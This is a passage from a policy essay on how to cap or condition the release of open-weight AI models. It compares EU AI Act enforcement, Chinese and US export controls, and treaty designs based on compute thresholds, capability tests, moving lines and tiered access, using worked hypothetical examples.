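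Article 55 does not limit how much risk a developer may leave in place, so it has no equivalent to level C in the capability clause proposed earlier. It also does not expressly require developers to test a model by fine-tuning it as an attacker would. The Commission could argue that the "state of the art" in testing now includes this, and that foreseeable use of open weights includes modified copies. OpenAI's worst-case study, the best-known example of such testing, used gpt-oss-120B, which was below the EU's compute threshold, so the presumption would not have triggered the study.

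Incident reporting is harder because the developer of an open-weight model has no logs of what people do with their copies. It has to rely on reports from users, hosting companies, security researchers and the press, and can't know how much it has missed. The requirement to report possible corrective measures is also less useful if no one has to apply them.

The cybersecurity duty fits open-source models least well. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense before release, particularly if tests might still lead the developer to keep them private. Once the weights are public, theft is no longer a concern, but the developer can still secure its unpublished models and make sure that nobody replaces the official files with altered ones. Reading the duty as a ban on publication is hard to reconcile with Articles 53 and 54 and recital 104, which all plainly presuppose that open-source models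 with systemic risk can be on the market.

### What an order to withdraw or recall could achieve

The European Commission also has stronger powers. According to its *Article 93* page, it may ask a developer to take steps to comply, to mitigate a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Before it can ask for mitigation, its evaluation of the model must have raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The text does not repeat that condition for restriction, withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate".

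The power would be most useful before publication. If a developer notifies the Commission during training and says it plans to publish the weights, the AI Office could request documents, evaluate the model and open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The developer might offer to provide only API access for six months while defenders prepare, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If the Commission restricted the release instead, its order would work like a capability cap on one model. It is unclear whether the Commission can issue such an order before a model reaches the market, because Article 93 does not specify when the power begins. A developer facing an order would have good reason to take that question to court.

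A withdrawal after publication could require the developer to delete its official files, close its hosted service and stop supplying the model to new customers. These steps would slow the model's spread, but existing copies would still work.

Article 93 also applies only to the model's provider. A cloud company that rents out access to someone else's open-weight model is not obviously covered, even though such companies may serve most users of a very large model. The Commission would need their cooperation or a different legal power. An order that covers only the EU market lets the developer keep publishing elsewhere, so people in Europe could still download the files from a foreign site.

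### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Commission says it prefers informal compliance dialogues with developers and will use its formal powers when those aren't enough. It can fine a developer up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler runs a firm that represents developers in the EU, and he says the firm saw the AI Office's approach first-hand.

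Accounts also differ on what the Commission asked. According to Mondaq, it sent one set of requests, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, to developers of some of the most advanced models. It sent a separate set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries or joined the informal dialogues. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language report from October, says that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which fits Mondaq's account better. The figure of 30 is therefore weak evidence of how many companies the Commission is questioning about dangerous capabilities.

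The Commission did not name the companies, so the reports don't show whether any of them publish open weights. If Mondaq is right about the larger set, an open licence would not be a defence, because the training summary and copyright policy are the two Article 53(1) duties that apply to every open-source model. A request for information is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

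According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the Commission can also learn about problems through complaint and whistleblower tools and a scientific panel of 60 experts. Firms that build products on someone else's model can report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These firms may be especially useful sources on open-weight models because they can see faults in their products that the developer cannot monitor.

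Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, but not to Kimi K3, from July 2026. It spares developers from reconstructing old records in a hurry, but any risk assessment the Act requires for an older open-weight model could come more than two years after people started downloading the weights.

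### What a treaty could borrow

Several of the EU's procedures would transfer fairly easily to a treaty because they don't depend on the EU's particular institutions. The treaty could require developers to give notice as soon as they know that a training run will cross a threshold, and let an expert panel issue warnings about models below it. It could treat free downloads the same way as sales, require developers to have a contact in each party's territory, and accept complaints from companies that use a model. Most of these procedures would help whether the treaty capped compute or capability.

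A treaty would need to change the Act's wording. "In the course of a commercial activity" might not cover a government-funded joint project that gave its weights away, or an anonymous person who leaked a model, so a release cap should apply to publication by anyone. The cap should also tie its threshold to a level of danger instead of the current frontier. Since nobody can recall published weights, it should require the developer to wait for an answer before publishing.

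Other parts of the system depend on EU institutions that a treaty would have to replace. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but its guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the Act means. Developers also have procedural rights under the EU's general law on product supervision, which a recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page extends to them. The United States and China have no shared court whose rulings both must accept, so their treaty would need its own panel for disputes. It would also need a rule that the weights stay private until the panel decides, because publishing them during the case would make the decision almost pointless.

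The EU can influence foreign developers mostly because they want to do business there. A company that sells API access in Europe could lose customers or pay a fine linked to its worldwide revenue. A company that publishes weights for free and has no staff, assets or paying customers in Europe has much less to lose, and Europeans may be able to download its models even if it ignores the Commission. A treaty could reach such developers by requiring their own governments to stop them from publishing, but only if those governments joined and enforced the rule.

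## Rules that combine compute and capability

The EU already combines compute and capability loosely. It presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP and lets the Commission designate smaller models. A treaty could instead test only the models above a compute threshold, bar the open release of any model that exceeds either a compute or a capability limit, set the limit relative to the best model already public, or widen access in steps as evidence comes in. Each design has its own flaws, some of which already appear in Chinese and US export rules.

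### Compute as a filter for tests

In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, compute is an "initial filter" for choosing which models public evaluators examine. The AI safety institutes may also ask for a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the risks are below a stated level. A release cap built the same way would bar publication only if:

compute > T and score ≥ C

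T is the compute threshold and C is the test score at which a model counts as dangerous.

A compute threshold that triggers testing can be much lower than one that triggers a ban, because an unnecessary test costs less than an unnecessary ban. Suppose a test costs $1 million and catches 80% of dangerous models, and publishing a dangerous model does $10 billion of harm. Testing is then worthwhile if a model has more than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being dangerous. If banning the model would cost the public $50 million in lost benefits, a ban without a test is worthwhile only if that chance is above 1 in 200. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two probabilities would remain even if the figures changed a lot.

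If a compute threshold decides which models are tested, nobody tests the models below it, including dangerous distilled ones. Scholefield and colleagues partly address this by letting the institutes add other measures to the threshold. A treaty could, for example, require testing for every model trained on pathogen data, whatever its size.

### Either trigger is enough

A stricter rule bars publication if:

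compute > T or score ≥ C

Here the compute threshold is a backstop for the tests, since it blocks a very large model even if testers miss a dangerous ability. The threshold proposed by PauseAI, a campaign group, also combines several measures, namely 10^25 FLOP, the number of parameters, and capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. PauseAI concedes that capabilities are hard to predict.

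The next table compares the rules, again with invented numbers. It assumes that 60% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones are above T, that 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones fail the tests, and that the tests are equally accurate above and below T.

| Rule | Dangerous models published | Harmless models barred |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | 40% | 15% |
| Capability cap | 20% | 5% |
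| Filter, then tests | 52% | 0.75% |
| Either trigger | 8% | 19% |

If every rule uses the same T, the filter lets through the largest share of dangerous models and the either-trigger rule the smallest. But the parties could lower the filter's T until 95% of dangerous models were above it, which would cut the share of dangerous models published from 52% to 24%, close to the capability cap's 20%. Developers of the smallest models would still avoid the cost of a test.

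The either-trigger rule has no similar remedy for its 19%. Raising T would allow the release of some harmless models, but it would also weaken the backstop. The rule suits negotiators who distrust the tests and think releasing a dangerous model would be far worse than blocking a harmless one.

### A line that follows the best public model

A moving line turns marginal risk into a rule. A developer may publish a model if:

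score ≤ best public score + m

Here m is a small margin. The rule is fair to latecomers. Under a fixed cap, a firm that published a strong model before the treaty could have the only open-weight model of that class, while its rivals would have to keep equivalent models private.

The comparison between a new model and a public one has to cover each dangerous capability separately, since a model that is weaker overall might be better at biology. Testers also have to fine-tune the public model as thoroughly as the new one, which OpenAI did not do when it compared gpt-oss with rival models.

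The limit can rise in small steps, which a fixed ceiling is meant to prevent. It can also jump if a state outside the treaty publishes a much stronger model, because every party may then publish models of the same strength. The least cautious state therefore effectively sets the limit for everyone.

### Access that widens with evidence

Each of the three rules above either allows or forbids publication. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that the safer a model is shown to be, the more open it may be. Most models could stay fully open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the paper suggests two more restricted forms of access.

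A verified-access programme lets credentialed researchers download a model's weights. Biomedical databases such as dbGaP and the UK Biobank already control access to sensitive data in this way. A sandbox instead lets researchers experiment with the model in an isolated environment, without getting the weights.

Downloaded weights can leak. If each of 20 approved groups has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. With 100 groups, it is 63%. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, but it limits what researchers can do and costs money to run. Özcan and colleagues want developers who believe in openness to bear such costs.

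They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier of openness, in which case most of the world would never get access to them. Better methods of tracing copies might later allow the tiers to be more open. A treaty would have to specify the evidence required to move a model to a more open tier. It might require a pass in worst-case tests, then six months of hosted use without a serious incident, and then confirmation that defenders have fixed the weaknesses the model can find. A regulator can reverse every step except publication of the weights, so that step should require the strongest evidence.

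### China's draft export controls

China has drafted a rule that combines compute, size and rank. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to IT Home's summary, 23 of them are AI technologies and the consultation ends on 15 November.

The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, sets out the conditions for large models. An export licence could be necessary for the core technology of a model that meets any one of these:

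- its training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it meets a stated standard of being among the world's leaders

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate copies, source code and training methods. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the South China Morning Post in describing the third condition as a top-ten place on relevant leaderboards.

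Accounts differ on how the conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the restricted models are those that were trained on "important data" (data whose leak could harm national security or the economy) and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. The law firm treats training on important data as a separate ground for control, and says a model exempt from that ground is still subject to the size and compute conditions. An Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, also joins size and world-leading capability with "or". The law firm's reading is the most detailed of the three, so the triggers are probably alternatives.

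A rule that applied only to models above both 10^26 FLOP and the size line would almost certainly not cover Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion total parameters, well over the size line, but it would pass 10^26 FLOP only if Moonshot trained it on about ten times as many tokens as it used for Kimi K2.

The leaderboard condition is a kind of capability trigger, but it measures general ability or popularity, which are weak indicators of danger. A model can rank highly for writing and arithmetic without helping anyone make a weapon, and a small model specialised in pathogens would never appear on the list. *Beyond the Binary* gives a related example from 2025. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not match the tests behind Anthropic's warning that Opus 4 might help with weapons. The Straits Times reports that safety is among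 the ranked measures. If so, a model could become subject to controls partly because it ranks highly for safety.

A rule that covers only the ten best models also has a threshold that rises as models improve. Once ten better models exist, a model is no longer covered, though its weights are as dangerous as before. If a treaty stopped progress, ten models would stay covered indefinitely, even if all of them were harmless.

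Other entries in the draft address danger more directly. China would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. These entries depend partly on sensitive uses, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, rather than on a test score.

#### What the draft does to published weights

The draft would do little to stop a developer from publishing. In answers reproduced in IT Home's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source AI exports, granted more or less as soon as the exporter files. The rules would not cover API access or technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* also reports the public-domain exclusion.

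A Chinese firm may therefore need an ordinary licence to give restricted weights to one foreign cloud company, but could get an automatic one to give the same weights to everyone. Once published, the weights are outside the controls. Treating publication more leniently is defensible if the government wants to protect its firms' trade secrets, since a firm that publishes has chosen to give its secrets away. But it is backwards as a safety rule, because nobody can reverse publication.

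It is uncertain how automatic the licences would be. Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who finds the practical meaning of immediate clearance unclear and thinks the new duties could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing is leaving the flow of open models alone for now but making clear that it could stop that flow.

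One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including licences that let foreigners use model weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue and suggests that Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license. On 17 November, two days after the consultation closed, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue changes as a draft.

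### The American rule, and where controls can take hold

The United States, by contrast, exempted open weights. On 13 January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that created export category 4E091 for certain closed model weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the rule excluded models whose weights were publicly released. A company might therefore need a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer but not to publish them.

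The rule had little lasting effect. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration was not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

That same month, the administration used export law against hosted models instead. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a 12 June directive that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable came back on 1 July with more safeguards.

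Khawam concludes that export controls can also work on open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most useful one is surely the moment before publication, when one developer holds the files. After publication, governments have some control through hosting companies and the supply of chips, but mainly over very large models.

An article in Just Security argues against any export controls on open models, because developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about domestic misuse. It recommends deciding model by model instead. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban but argues that open models should not be exempt from duties to reduce risk. A compute filter followed by capability tests fits both positions fairly well.

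American free-speech law could also affect the choice. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless. Courts have generally expected systems that license speech to have definite criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. A compute threshold easily meets the first requirement. A capability cap would need a published pass mark and a deadline for testers, but testers might prefer to keep both flexible.

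Other countries may object for different reasons. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a ban on open-weight models could work and how it would affect digital sovereignty. A government that runs public services on downloaded models so that no foreign company can cut it off would have a lot to lose from a strict cap.

### Four models under seven rules

The four invented models below show how the designs differ. Suppose testers score each model from 0 to 100 on how much it helps with cyberattacks, a score of 60 or more counts as dangerous, and the best public model scores 55. None of the four is dangerous in any other field.

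| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cyber score | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 5×10^24 | 75 | Bar |
| Large model | 5×10^25 | 30 | Publish |
| Small model | 10^22 | 5 | Publish |
| Fine-tune of the best public model | 4×10^24 for the original, plus 10^20 | 62 | Bar |

The fine-tuned model was trained on a data set that did not exist when testers examined the original model. The moving threshold has a margin of 10 points, so it permits scores up to 65. The tiered rule requires testing for every model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Approved users get access to models that fail, and models that pass must be hosted for six months before their weights can be released.

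| Rule | Distilled model | Large model | Small model | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap at 10^25 | Published, wrongly | Barred, wrongly | Published | Published, wrongly |
| Capability cap | Barred | Published | Published after a test | Barred |
| Filter at 10^25, then tests | Published, wrongly | Published | Published | Published, wrongly |
| Filter at 10^23, then tests | Barred | Published | Published | Barred |
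| Either trigger, with T at 10^25 | Barred | Barred, wrongly | Published after a test | Barred |
| Moving line | Barred | Published | Published after a test | Published, wrongly |
| Tiers | Approved users only | Published after six months | Published | Approved users only |

The compute cap and the 10^25 FLOP filter don't cover the distilled model unless the compute total also includes what was used to train its teacher. A 10^23 FLOP filter covers it without the need to trace the teacher.

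If the tests are accurate, the large model is the main one that the compute cap and the either-trigger rule wrongly bar. The table assumes that every score is accurate, which favors the capability cap. If testers had missed a dangerous ability in the large model, only the two rules that barred it would have been correct.

Every rule lets the developer publish the small model, but some require the developer to pay for a capability test first. Training the model cost about $10,000 at MIRI's prices, and a thorough worst-case test would cost far more. A student or a small university group would probably give up, so the capability cap could keep harmless models private even if none ever failed the test.

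The fine-tune is the hardest case. The compute cap and the filter at 10^25 miss it because its 10^20 FLOP hardly changes the total. The moving line permits it because it scores only seven points above the best public model. Once released, it becomes the best public model, and the next developer may publish a model that scores 72.

The filter at 10^23 catches the fine-tune only if the compute count includes the original model's training. But then every other fine-tune of the same model needs a test too, including medical assistants and translation tools. National Law Review estimates that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on one family of Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen. No treaty body could test all of those by hand. Exempting small modifications would reduce the testing, but it would also exempt this fine-tune, which used 0.0025% of the original compute.

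A workable compromise might be to let people publish minor fine-tunes without a test, and have hosting sites run a cheap automatic check and send suspicious files to the treaty's testers. This would miss some dangerous models. A "barred" entry in the last column mostly gives hosting sites a reason to remove the file, since people can still share copies.

Of the seven rules, a low compute threshold followed by capability tests gets all four cases right with the least burden on small developers. This holds only while the threshold stays low enough, which depends on who can change it.

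### Who may change the line, and how fast

Miotti's treaty sets a minimum of one review a year. At the rates of algorithmic progress given earlier, a compute threshold could become 3 to 60 times too loose in that time. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler think reviews might be necessary every couple of months. With a review every two months, the threshold would become 1.2 to 2 times too loose between reviews.

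States cannot renegotiate a treaty that often, and in many countries a legislature must approve changes to the text. The numbers therefore belong in an annex that a designated body can change without new ratification. Scholefield and colleagues would let the AI safety institutes set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it, though their list of provisions contains no voting rule. Özcan and colleagues cite a useful precedent, the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the Chemical Weapons Convention.

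National governments can act much faster. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic took Fable offline within a day. But the letter was private, and the reasons for it were unclear even to specialists. Other parties would not accept a treaty body that worked this way. China's commerce ministry offers a month of consultation and promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are outdated. Removing outdated technologies suits a policy of protecting a technological lead, but an outdated model can still be dangerous.

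The voting rule should reflect that a mistaken release, unlike a mistaken delay, is permanent. If a council of fifteen states needs ten votes to loosen the cap, six states can block the change. If tightening also needs ten votes, six states whose firms profit from publishing can block that too, and the cap stays where it is while algorithms improve. Letting six votes tighten the cap would remove this deadlock, and any six states could then order a tightening as well as block a loosening.

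Six states could abuse this power to hold back a rival's products. The treaty could limit each cut to a factor of ten, make the group publish its evidence, and apply the cut to all developers equally. The United States and China might still insist on a veto in both directions, as they have in the draft by Scher and colleagues. In that case, it would be safer to schedule regular cuts and let the two countries veto only departures from the schedule.

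The threshold for a capability cap needs fewer changes than the one for a compute cap, but someone must replace a test once its questions leak or every strong model passes it. Deciding whether a new test is equivalent to the old one is partly a technical matter, and a state could use that decision to move the threshold without a vote. Testers could reduce this risk by running both tests on the same published models and setting the new pass mark so that the same models fail.

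### Ending the cap, and leaving it

Parties also need to know when a cap might end. Nobody yet knows what evidence would show that unrestricted release was safe, so it would be hard to write the conditions for ending the cap into the treaty at the start. Parties could instead fix a period, such as five years, and set up a new organisation on the first day to specify the conditions for lifting restrictions by the end of that period. Its researchers would have better evidence than the negotiators had, gathered over those five years. States would also be more likely to sign a treaty with a date attached.

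The default that applies if the organisation is late, or if the parties reject its conditions, could matter more than the conditions themselves. A cap that lapses by default lets states that favour open release get their way by obstructing the work, while a cap that continues by default gives states that favour strict limits the same option. Wrongly letting the cap lapse would be worse than wrongly keeping it, which favours continuing by default, perhaps with a shorter renewal each time so that the parties keep revisiting the question.

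Scher and colleagues would let a party withdraw from the treaty early, with twelve months' notice, if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to help the other parties certify that it would be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it left. As stronger barriers, they suggest that new chips could need continuing approval from several states to run, or that important data centres could be located in third countries, which could seize them.

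These measures would work less well for a release cap. A departing state's developers may hold finished models that the cap kept private, and they could publish all of them on the first day after withdrawal, because locked chips do not prevent file copying. The year of notice would help defenders prepare, but every developer in that country would also know when it could legally publish its weights.

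Drafters could deal with part of this by making the duty outlast membership:

> The duty not to publish the weights of a model trained while this treaty was in force for a Party continues after that Party withdraws.

A government that had decided to leave the treaty might ignore such a clause. The parties could make that harder by keeping the only complete copies of the most dangerous unreleased models in jointly controlled data centres from the start. Companies would resist because those weights would be among their most valuable property, and a state that thought it might later leave would have the same reason to refuse.
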